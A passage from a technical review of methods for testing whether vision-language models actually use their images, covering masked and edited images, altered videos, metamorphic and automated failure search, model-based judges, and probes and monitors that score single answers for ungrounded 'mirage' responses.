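These "yes" answers may be correct. A black patch in the shape of a bicycle still looks like a bicycle, and a black patch on a baseball player's hand probably covers a glove. The rectangular mask also hides the object's outline and some of its surroundings, which may be why it had a larger effect. If a photograph shows six chairs and the mask covers one, "yes" is still correct. A person shown the masked picture might also say "yes", so this kind of test needs human answers for comparison.

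Replacing the object makes the correct answer clearer, as long as the editor removes every instance of it. The answer should then always be "no", but the models still answered "yes" to between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the questions. This is stronger evidence that the models based their answers on the scene, because the edited image showed something else in the object's place.

Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured "yes":

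Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Every alteration lowered this margin, even those that left most answers unchanged, so the object did affect the models. But after a swap, the margin was still more favourable to "yes" than with no image, which suggests that the rest of the scene supported the answer.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used blurring to give every question a sensitivity score. A program picks out the main noun in the question, finds the matching region and blurs it. The score is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

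VSI(x, q; f) = KL(f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q))

Here *f* is the model, *q* is the question, *x* is the image, and x_σ is the same image with the region blurred at strength σ. Zhang counted a score below 0.05 as insensitive. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions scored below this threshold.

The threshold is harder to reach when the model is confident. Suppose blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 99.9% to 99%. The probability of "no" rises tenfold and Lan and colleagues' margin falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but the divergence is only about 0.007. The probability of "yes" would have to fall to about 95% for the score to reach 0.05. A low score therefore means that the blur did not come close to changing the model's answer, though the region may still have influenced it.

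A model may also be right to keep its answer when part of the image is blurred. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and for these there is no correct region to blur. If the program blurs a false match, the answer should still be "no". If it finds no confident match, it blurs the whole image, which is a different test. Even a correct region may be redundant. When Lan and colleagues randomly deleted three quarters of the visual tokens before they reached the language model, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE fell by only about 3%.

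Zhang's own control supports this. On 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was below the threshold 41.5% of the time when the relevant region was blurred. When the whole image was blurred, it was below the threshold only 6% of the time, so it was nearly always sensitive to the image as a whole.

Questions that scored low on one model tended to score low on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). Zhang attributes the insensitivity to the questions themselves and to a common style of pretraining. But the same procedure chose the region to blur for all six models. If it chose the wrong part of a picture, every model would seem insensitive on that question. The same would happen if the scene made the object easy to guess.

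Zhang then tested whether the information was getting lost inside the models. On 83 questions with low scores, a simple classifier given the vision encoder's output could tell blurred images from sharp ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the model's top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But a classifier that guesses is right half the time, so the gap would be 0.5 even if the encoder's output held no trace of the blur and the answer never changed. Detecting blur is also easier than identifying what the blurred region contained.

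Low sensitivity did not reliably predict wrong answers. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. But on MMVP, which tests basic visual features, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. A developer could use low sensitivity to choose questions for closer inspection, but should not count those questions as failures.

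*SIVA-RL* (2026), a method for training VLMs by reinforcement learning, takes account of this ambiguity. In its tests, random masks, swapped patches and black images each lowered performance in some cases but not in others. The method trains the model to be sensitive to changes that sharply lower its performance and to ignore those that leave it about the same. The limitation is that the method uses the model's own performance to determine which changes matter. If the model can answer a question correctly from the text alone, its performance will stay the same even when the mask covers the evidence.

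### Editing the image so that the answer changes

An edit can keep a familiar scene while changing the detail the question asks about. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in VLMBias, a benchmark of 1,392 images. It includes three-legged birds, five-legged dogs, Adidas shoes with four stripes, and flags with a star or stripe added or removed. The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", are worded neutrally so they don't suggest the familiar number.

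Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, answered every question correctly on a sample of 66 unedited images. On the benchmark itself, they averaged 17.05%, and the best model, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. Vo and colleagues also recorded whether each wrong answer was the usual one, such as two legs for a chicken. The grids have no familiar count, so their "usual" answer is the one that fits the pattern of the surrounding cells.

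| Images | Usual answer | Another wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 94.1% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Chessboards with one piece removed or replaced | 67.9% | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 43.5% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| All seven subjects | 75.7% | 7.3% | 17.1% |
| All seven subjects, background removed | 35.1% | 26.7% | 38.1% |

The models were right more often on the chessboards than on the grids, even though they departed from the usual answer less often on the chessboards (32%) than on the grids (57%). Many of the departures on the grids were other wrong answers, so counting departures alone would make the grid results look much better than the chessboard results.

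The last row shows the same thing. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from images to test whether the backgrounds prompted the models' usual answers. The share of usual answers fell by about 41 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about half as much. The remaining answers changed to other errors, which suggests that the models also had trouble counting.

The models' perfect score on unedited images doesn't rule out poor counting. A model can know that a chessboard has eight rows without counting them, so the score shows only that the models knew the subjects. Their answers on the edited images are better evidence that they relied on prior knowledge, because they gave the familiar number 94% of the time. A model that only counted badly would sometimes say that a five-legged dog has four legs and sometimes six.

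The 17% average across the seven subjects also includes some unedited pictures, because one subject, optical illusions, appears in both original and edited forms. The models averaged 50.9% on the two forms together, but 23.7% on the edited illusions alone. Using the edited-only figure lowers the overall average to about 13%.

Editing can introduce flaws, such as an added leg that is blurred, badly attached or easy to mistake for a shadow. Image generators also have the same biases as the models under test. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. People therefore reviewed every generated image and rejected unclear ones. The results on flags and boards are more reliable because those images were produced by code and had no editing artefacts. The models still got only 9% of the flags right, and 2% of the questions about the rows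 and columns of game boards. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of the images were hard for people too.

Instructions to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little. GPT-5 and Grok-4 had similar problems, but they also date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families, they gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. But on Ahmed and colleagues' invalid images, Qwen2.5-VL's mirage rate fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion. A larger model can therefore be better at rejecting an unsuitable image but rely more on expectation when it reads a suitable one.

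### Altering videos

Video adds motion and order, which a single frame may not reveal. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with altered videos, though they did not run every test on every model. They also had people attempt a sample of each task.

The camera-motion test uses simple scenes where only the camera moves, by panning, tilting or zooming. There are six possible answers, so guessing would score 16.7% on average. People scored 98%, and the eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Sethuraman and colleagues interpret the four scores below 16.7% as a bias away from the correct answer, but these scores are also consistent with guessing. The test used at most 500 videos, and even with 500, guessing would score between about 13% and 20% in 95% of attempts.

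Another test spreads each video frame over four copies, each showing about 19% of the picture in thin strips on a black background. People can combine the strips as the video plays, and on questions about time they kept 97% of the answers they had got right on the original videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 11%, and its accuracy dropped from 74% to 8%.

To test whether the models were failing because black strips are unusual inputs, Sethuraman and colleagues arranged the same masked frames in a two-by-two grid within a single image. Every model recovered most of its lost accuracy, which suggests that the main difficulty was combining information across frames. However, the questions had a "cannot determine" option. A model that chose it was marked wrong but did not invent anything, so low accuracy here measures a lack of ability more than a rate of grounding failures.

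Sethuraman and colleagues tested whether models notice temporal changes in videos by shuffling frames, mixing scenes and cutting out several seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 30.6% of these changes, while people detected 97%. It did almost as well as people on visible changes such as inserted objects and altered colours (91.3% against 93%). The test has no chance level because the models described the videos in their own words and a language model judged the descriptions. One model still described a candle as melting when the video was played backwards and showed it growing.

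The test of language shortcuts uses questions about which step in a cooking video came first or last, or in what order the steps happened. In one version, the steps appear in an unusual order, such as serving the food before cooking it. In the others, the video is black or shows something unrelated, and the correct response is to point this out.

| | Black video | Unusual order | Unrelated video |
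|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

Between 56% and 70% of the models' errors matched the answer that the usual order of a recipe would suggest, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. These are percentages of errors only, so a model that makes few mistakes can still have a high percentage.

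Which model looks best depends on how the video is altered. GPT-5-nano was far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recognising a black video, but far worse when the steps were out of order or the video was unrelated. Video length can also affect scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.3% on ten-second black videos and 1.0% on 45-second ones, while GPT-5-nano, which always received the same number of frames, stayed at about 56%.

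## Automated search for failures

A fixed question set can only reveal the kinds of failure its designers thought to test for. A team might test a medical VLM with questions about pacemakers that aren't in the image and films that weren't supplied, and never learn that it misreads a slightly dark film when the question contains a typo. Automated search starts from an image and question that the model handles correctly, generates many variants, and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. People still choose the starting cases and the kinds of change, but they don't have to predict which variants will cause failures.

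The main difficulty is determining the correct answer for each generated image, known as the oracle problem. People who edit an image by hand, as for the three-legged birds in VLMBias, know the new correct answer, but when a program generates thousands of variants, nobody is available to label each one.

### Checking relations between answers

Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate to each other, even when nobody knows the correct output for either. A tester may not know how many nodules an X-ray shows, but erasing one should not raise the model's count.

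MetaVQA, from 2021, applies this to visual question answering. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) reports that MetaVQA detects the objects in an image and generates questions about which objects are there and how many. It then changes the question, for instance by negating it, or changes the image by inserting or removing an object. If it adds a second dog, the model's count of dogs should rise by one.

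*ROME* (2023) tests image captions by erasing objects from a photograph, one after another. Each later image can contain only objects that were in the earlier one. Suppose a model captions the original "a dog beside a bicycle" and, after the bicycle is erased, writes "a dog beside a bench". Erasing a bicycle cannot add a bench, so the model either invented the bench in the second caption or omitted it from the first. ROME reports the pair as suspicious, and a person must determine which caption is wrong. If the model invents the bench in both captions, the second adds no new object and ROME reports nothing.

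Many metamorphic relations require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a slight blur. A model that ignores its images will satisfy every image relation of this kind. To catch it, a tester needs a relation that requires the answer to change, for example after removing an object that the model has to count. *See, Think, Use* (2026) instead compares a model's answers on paired images with the model's own description of each image. A change in the answer can then be evidence that the model used the image, even without a labelled answer.

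### Mining failures from existing data

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, introduced a system called MultiMon, which looks for failures in a large collection of sentences. It relies on "erroneous agreement": if two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong. MultiMon has three steps:

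1. It compares all the sentences in pairs using CLIP, a model that many image generators rely on to turn text into vectors. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP vectors that a separate text model rates as different in meaning, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
2. A language model reads these pairs and describes general patterns, for example that CLIP ignores quantifiers.
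3. A language model writes new pairs that fit each description, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those as well.

With GPT-4, the procedure produced 14 patterns of failure, including failures to encode negation and spatial differences. Without the mined pairs, language models proposed only two of the 14, so most of the patterns came from the data. Tong and colleagues then gave 100 of the new pairs to image generators such as Midjourney 5.1. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% when the procedure started from random pairs of sentences.

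These experiments tested text encoders and image generators, not VLMs that answer questions, but the principle applies to any output. If a VLM writes the same report for a film with pneumonia and a film without it, at least one of the reports is wrong. The method misses cases where both reports are wrong in different ways.

Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, let a large VLM run the whole search. They were building a small VLM for phones and used Qwen3.6-27B as its examiner. In each round, the examiner looks at an image, writes new questions aimed at the small model's known weaknesses, grades the answers, and updates a catalogue of weaknesses. The search chooses each image from a data source *s* with a probability proportional to

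ε/|S| + (1 − ε) · r_s

where |S| is the number of sources, r_s is the failure rate so far on source *s*, and ε is 0.35. The first term keeps every source in play, and the second favours sources where the model has been failing. The search found hallucinations, refusals and garbled arithmetic, none of which were in the catalogue that Hashmi and colleagues started with.

The formula also shows why such a search can't estimate how often a model fails. Suppose two sources have failure rates of 10% and 50%. The search would take about 32% of its images from the first and 68% from the second, and the model would fail on 37% of them. With equal numbers from each source, it would fail on 30%.

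### VLTest

Duan and colleagues built VLTest, published in October 2026, to find failures that appear only when the image and the text both change. It covers three tasks: deciding whether a caption matches a photograph, judging a statement about two images, and answering questions from Goyal and colleagues' rebalanced VQA data. It works as follows:

1. **Choose a starting case, or seed.** VLTest passes the image through VQGAN, a network that compresses it into a 32-by-32 grid of codes and then rebuilds it. There are 8,192 possible codes, which work like a vocabulary of visual words. Rebuilding can itself alter details, so all later comparisons use the rebuilt image. VLTest keeps the seed only if the rebuilt image has the same correct answer and the model gives that answer.
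2. **Vary the image.** VLTest takes the 15 most common codes in the grid, replaces each with another code wherever it occurs, and decodes the result. Similar codes produce subtle changes and distant codes produce larger ones.
3. **Vary the text.** One language model paraphrases the text, and another replaces up to five words in each paraphrase. VLTest keeps the versions closest in meaning to the original.
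4. **Filter the variants.** A text variant has to imply the original and follow from it, according to a model trained to detect this. An image variant has to look similar enough to the original. For some inputs, VLTest also checks how well the image and text match. Before filtering, 79% of text variants and 87% of image variants kept the correct answer. Among those that passed the text and image filters, the shares were 93% and 95%.
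5. **Test single changes.** The model receives up to 500 image variants with the original text and up to 500 text variants with the original image.
6. **Test joint changes.** The model receives up to 1,000 combinations of these variants, beginning with those whose two parts it handled correctly on their own.
7. **Confirm the failures.** The oracle is another VLM, Llama 4 Maverick. It receives the seed with its known answer and decides whether that answer still holds for the variant, without seeing the tested model's output. In a separate call, it decides whether the output is wrong.

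One of the failures concerned a photograph of donuts. The image variant shifted their shading, and the text variant reworded the question. These were the model's four answers:

| | "What color are the donuts?" | "Which color do these donuts have?" |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt photograph | brown | brown |
| Photograph with shifted shading | brown | **yellow** |

The correct answer was "brown" in all four cases. The model answered correctly when only the shading or only the wording changed, so neither change caused the error alone. Duan and colleagues call this an attributed joint failure. A tester who had run only the last combination would not have known whether the image, the wording or both caused the error.

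The two changes may each weaken the model's preference for "brown" a little, and together reverse it. To check this, Duan and colleagues compare margins, here log p(brown) − log p(yellow). Suppose the margin is 2.0 for the seed, 0.9 with the new shading and 0.8 with the new wording. The changes lower the margin by 1.1 and 1.2, so if their effects add, the joint margin should be 2.0 − 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.3, which favours "yellow". If the single changes had left margins of 1.5 and 1.2, the predicted joint margin would be +0.7, and a joint failure would mean that the changes had interacted. Among the joint failures for which they could calculate margins, 16.5% were interactions, and the rest came from two smaller weaknesses adding up.

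Across six pairs of a task and a specialised model, VLTest found 148,314 candidate failures, which are outputs that no longer matched the reference answer. The oracle confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. In another 14.8%, the variant had changed the correct answer, so a different output was appropriate. Human labellers who checked a sample agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the reported failures, depending on the task and type of failure.

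The full four-way check rejected 22.5% of the joint candidates. The check on the joint input removed 19.7%, and the single-change controls removed another 2.8%. In 8.3% of joint candidates, the two changes together altered the correct answer although neither did so alone. After the full check, 91 to 197 attributed joint failures remained per 1,000 joint calls. The range was 112 to 250 on four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results for those two commercial models come from only about 40 seeds per task.

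VLTest cannot detect a model that ignores its images. Such a model gives the same output for the joint input as for the new text with the original image, so it can never produce an attributed joint failure, which requires the first output to be wrong and the second to be right. VLTest also does not report outputs that still match the original answer. If an edit turned the donuts yellow and the model still answered "brown", VLTest would miss the error. A developer who gets a low failure count from this kind of search still has to run tests in which the correct answer changes.

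### Counting what the search finds

VLTest selects both the seeds and the order of the combinations, so a result of 197 failures per 1,000 calls does not mean that the model will fail 19.7% of the time in use. The 197 failures are also not separate faults, since a hundred failing versions of the donut photograph could all result from one weakness. In the main experiment, the 85,390 attributed joint failures came from 600 pairings of a model with a seed, or about 142 per pairing.

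*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) shows how much test results depend on what a tester counts. Wan and Wang applied five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text error to 1,500 questions and their images, each at four strengths, which gives 40 single changes and 400 combinations per question. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question contained character errors, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made.

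The same model passed the original test and all 40 single changes on 540 questions. It failed only 0.5% of the joint tests on these questions, but 28.7% of the questions had at least one failure. If failures had been independent and equally likely on every question, about 87% of the questions would have had one, so the failures were concentrated in particular questions. Testing only the strongest version of each combination would have missed some of these questions, because the model failed another joint test on 14.1% of the questions where it passed all 25 of the strongest versions.

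Trying all 400 combinations takes a lot of compute, so Wan and Wang looked for a better order in which to test them. With 25 joint tests per question on two Qwen models, they found 65% to 68% of the vulnerable questions when they started with the strongest changes, and about 80% when they started with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models. A developer with test records from earlier models can therefore find more of a new model's vulnerable questions with the same number of tests.

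The search method also affects which weaknesses look most important. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compared guided search with random sampling on systems that describe the inside of a car. For three of the systems, the most frequent error under both methods was mistaking one direction of a baby seat for the other. The second most frequent was misdetecting a suitcase under guided search, but making the reverse mistake about the baby seat under random sampling.

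Automated search also generates inputs similar to the seeds it starts from. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their variants resemble the seeds, which come from public datasets that the models may have seen in training. Testing a model on thousands of altered photographs of donuts and tennis courts reveals little about how it reads X-rays. A search that finds no failures also does not justify the 3/n bound on the failure rate, because that bound requires inputs drawn from the conditions of use.

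### Robots and the difference between failing and not seeing

Some models turn camera images and instructions directly into a robot's movements. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) searches for simulated scenes in which four such models fail to pick up an object. Each scene contains one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge, whose position and orientation vary. The search first tries widely different scenes and trains a simple classifier to predict which ones cause failures. In one version, it then sorts new scenes by how much they differ from those already tested, runs the first one that the classifier predicts will cause a failure, and retrains the classifier on the result.

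| Model | Failures in random scenes | Failures in varied scenes without a classifier | Failures with the best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Making the scenes more varied barely helped find failures, while learning from earlier failures helped a lot for every model that didn't already fail almost everywhere. Kanwal and colleagues report that GR00T-N1.6's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7% when only the choice of scenes changed.

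These task failures are not necessarily grounding failures. A robot may locate a can correctly and then knock it over, but this test records only whether the robot lifted the object. To find out whether vision was at fault, a tester would have to check separately whether the robot's movements followed the object's position.

A model can also succeed at a task without using its images. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs as controllers in driving and drone simulators without training them for the task. In the driving simulator, a policy that always chose "slow" travelled 514 metres on average and crashed in 3% of episodes. A scripted controller that knew the true positions of the other cars travelled 445 metres and crashed in 37.5%. The script was weak, but the comparison shows that the simulator rewards always choosing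 "slow". Qwen3.5-9B chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of 12 episodes.

To test grounding separately, de Curtò and colleagues gave each model the same prompt with the real image, a grey rectangle, random noise, an image from another moment or no image. They also sent the real image twice to measure how often the model's choice of action changed by chance. Kimi-K3 chose a different action 79% of the time when it received the identical image again, so the 77% rate of change with the grey rectangle is not evidence that its choices depended on the image.

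MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose "slow" for 142 of 144 real images and "stop" whenever the image was grey, noisy or missing. The model was mainly detecting whether there was a road scene, so a test that only removed the image would wrongly suggest perfect grounding.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B did respond to distance, as it tended to stop when the car ahead was about 5 metres away and slow down at about 27 metres. De Curtò and colleagues then applied a metamorphic relation in which mirroring the scene across the road should change "left" to "right". In 50 cases where the model had chosen "left", it never switched to "right". It therefore used the image to judge distance but not direction. The images contained the necessary information, since a conventional program could measure the distance to the car ahead with an average error of 9 centimetres and swapped left and right correctly.

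The wording of the prompt also changed the results. Adding a few example answers raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's most common action from 37% to 96%. This is another reason to test with the product's own prompt.

### Using a model as the judge

Most of these searches produce too many results for people to check, so another model acts as the judge. VLTest provides some of the most detailed evidence on how well this works. Nine graduate students labelled samples of the judge's verdicts, with two working independently on each item. Their agreement with the judge was high, but each precision figure for attributed joint failures comes from only 20 to 39 examples. For judgements about pairs of images, precision was 89.5%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 97%. The judge's verdicts were also inconsistent on 2.8% of joint candidates, where it marked the reference answer as still correct and then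 marked a matching output as wrong.

As with a monitor's alarms, the judge's precision depends on what share of the candidates were real failures. The published figures imply a share of about 77%, assuming that 92% of the judge's confirmations and 90% of its rejections were correct. The judge then confirmed about 98% of the real failures and about 28% of the other candidates. If only one candidate in ten had been a real failure, little more than a quarter of the failures reported by the same judge would have been real.

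A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If it also misidentified the donuts in the altered photograph as yellow, it would judge that the correct answer had changed and reject a real failure. Duan and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the tested models. Some risk remains because models from different companies can be trained on the same pictures and labels. When people checked 200 rejected joint candidates, they agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections, depending on the task and the reason for rejection, so wrongful rejections were fairly uncommon in this experiment.

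Wan and Wang used a judge that was given only the question, the reference answers and the model's output. It can't misread the image, but it depends on the references being right and complete. When they reviewed 71 recorded failures themselves, they confirmed 57 as valid joint failures. Of the other 14, only four were answers that the judge should plainly have accepted, and the rest included disputes over synonyms, doubtful references and format. They also reran all the recorded joint failures for two Qwen models and reproduced about 90% of them, so chance variation explains only a small part of the results.

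In Hashmi and colleagues' search, the same model writes the questions, grades the answers and describes the weaknesses. If it misreads a chart, it can ask a question based on the error, mark a correct answer as wrong and add a nonexistent weakness to the catalogue.

A judge that is accurate in one search may not be accurate in another. VLTest's judge starts from a known answer and only has to decide whether it still holds. Ahmed and colleagues' judge had the harder task of recognising mirages, and people disagreed with its positive verdicts far more often. Developers therefore have to check a sample by hand for each search. The sample should include outputs that the search passed as correct, because checking only the reported failures cannot show how many the search missed.

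## Signals from inside the model and monitors of single answers

Question sets, edited images and automated search show how a VLM behaves across many inputs, but not whether the answer it has just given about one patient's X-ray is based on the image. Monitors are meant to assess this by scoring each answer. Developers tune them before release and can then use them in testing to select answers for review, or in the finished product to withhold answers.

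### Choosing a threshold

To tune a monitor, a developer collects answers from the model, labels each as sound or failed, and splits them into three groups. The developer trains the monitor on the first group if it needs training, chooses the threshold on the second (the validation set), and runs the final test on the third. If the developer uses the same answers to choose the threshold and run the final test, the monitor will look better than it is.

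Suppose a validation set has 1,000 answers, including 100 failures, and the developer withholds every answer that scores above the threshold:

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Sound answers flagged | Answer rate | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100% | 10% |
| High | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 93% | 5.4% |
| Medium | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 83% | 2.4% |
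| Low | 95 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 55% | 0.9% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of failures flagged against the share of sound answers flagged at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. In this example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.90. AUROC makes it easy to compare monitors, but a product has to use one threshold, which corresponds to a single point on the curve. The share of alarms that are correct at that threshold also depends on how common failures are.

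The last two columns of the table describe selective prediction, where a system answers only when it is likely to be right, and neither column is very informative without the other.

If the score is an accurate probability of failure *p*, costs can determine the threshold. Let C_e be the cost of releasing a failed answer and C_w the cost of withholding a sound one. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of p · C_e, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_w, so the developer should withhold the answer when

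p > C_w / (C_w + C_e)

If a released failure is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. Many scores, such as attention weights, are not probabilities, so the developer has to choose their thresholds from measured results like those in the table.

### Probes for failed recall

A probe takes little compute to run because it only multiplies activations the model has already computed by learned weights. It requires access to those activations and labelled answers from the same model.

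Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, trained probes to detect one kind of failure, where a model recognises something in a picture but can't recall a fact it knows about it. For example, a model might give the right year for Stonehenge's legal protection when the question names Stonehenge, but the wrong year when the question refers only to "the landmark in the image". They kept only questions where the model could name the pictured thing and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. They dropped questions it could answer with an uninformative picture, such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, seven models averaged 84.7% when the text named the thing and 42.1% when they had to rely on the picture.

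The probe was a linear classifier on the vector that one of these models, LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, computes at layer 20. Ashok and colleagues compared it with a threshold on perplexity, which measures how unsure the model was of its own words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of the *n* tokens in its answer. Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail.

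| Questions about | Always predicting the more common outcome | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81.5% | 55.0% | 99.3% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 64.0% | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Food | 66.5% | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Landmarks | 52.8% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| Mixed photographs (OKVQA) | 51.3% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

The probe was right more than 92% of the time on the four controlled sets but only 64% on OKVQA, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge. A model can fail on OKVQA questions in many ways, and the probe was trained on questions that isolate one kind of failure.

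Ashok and colleagues also used probes for selective prediction on datasets that the probes had not been trained on. Compared with perplexity alone, averaging the probe's prediction with perplexity raised the mean answer rate from 52.5% to 56.3% and lowered the mean error rate from 27.6% to 27.3%. The abstract gives these as absolute changes of 7.87% and 0.9%, but the paper's results show that those figures are averages of relative changes. On OKVQA, the probe did better alone than in combination. Its answer rate was 67%, compared with 58% for perplexity, and its error rate was 39%, compared with 42%, though both error rates are still too high for most uses.

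These results also suggest that the probes lost much of their accuracy on new data. If a probe is right 98.1% of the time on everyday objects and passes 52% of the answers, at most 3.7% of the answers it passes can be wrong. The probe trained on the other datasets passed 52% of these answers, and 23% of those it passed were wrong. If the two tests used similar questions, most of what the original probe had learned did not carry over. It may have learned which objects this model tends to get wrong, which would not help with landmarks.

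Miah and colleagues instead tested how well a probe detects whether the image belongs with the question. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90, but this dropped to 0.81 when they used an earlier layer chosen without tuning. A developer therefore has to choose the layer for each model using validation data.

### Mirage Probes

Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to detect answers that don't depend on the image even though the model received it. They inferred the labels by comparing the model's responses with and without the image:

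- An answer is mirage-like if the two responses match in content and wording, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts.
- An answer is non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model expresses uncertainty about the missing image or declines to answer.
- All other cases are ambiguous, and they left these out.

The second rule doesn't test whether the model uses an image when it has one. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer when it had no X-ray but often gave the same answer when the X-ray was swapped. If its refusals mentioned the missing image, this rule would label all its answers non-mirage-like. Leaving out the ambiguous cases also makes the task easier than in use, where a monitor has to score every answer.

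To stop probes from learning which topics tend to produce mirages, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. A small change in wording sometimes switched the model from one kind of response to the other. They paired a mirage-like and a non-mirage-like answer about the same image. As a baseline, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on only the words of the response. The probes used the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer. The table shows accuracy on individual benchmarks after training on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

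| Model and benchmark | Text baseline | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

On matched pairs, the linear probe beat the text baseline in all six cases, though by only 1 to 3 points in two of them. So the activations contain some information about the label that the words don't. But when Ben-Levi and colleagues used all the labelled answers, the text baseline beat this kind of probe in all six cases. A monitor in a product would also see unmatched answers. Some probes on attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer) were more accurate, but the paper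 reports the best of many heads as measured on the test data, which inflates the result.

The difference probe uses the activations with the image minus the activations without it. Its accuracy of up to 97% overstates its usefulness, because it requires a run without the image, and the labels themselves come from such a run. A developer who has done both runs can apply the labelling rule directly to the two responses. The ordinary probe requires no second run, so its accuracy better indicates what a monitor with little added compute could achieve.

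To study why mirages occur, Ben-Levi and colleagues introduced the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI):

PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q₀)

Here a* is the correct answer, Q is the question without its image, and Q₀ is the uninformative prompt "What is the answer?". If the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.50, PHI is log 2, or about 0.69. The average PHI for Ovis2.5-2B was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On average, the question's wording helped the model on the first two benchmarks but not on VQA-RAD. Mirages on VQA-RAD were more common on questions with a low PHI (correlation of −0.36).

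They take this as support for the two processes they suspect behind mirages. In one, the model forms an internal picture, or "spurious image", and in the other it answers straight from the text. On their reading, mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, while those on the other benchmarks come from a mixture of the two. If so, rewriting questions to remove clues would reduce only the text-based kind.

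The evidence for this is indirect. PHI measures only the probability of the correct answer, so it is also low when the wording strongly suggests a wrong one. A model that always answers "yes" to questions about fractures would have a low PHI on healthy patients without forming any internal picture. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages as requiring the image, but also 99% of those that didn't. To test for a spurious image, researchers would have to find the supposed representation, change it and see whether the answer changes.

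PHI also requires the correct answer, so it can describe a test set but can't serve as a monitor.

### Attention to the model's own words

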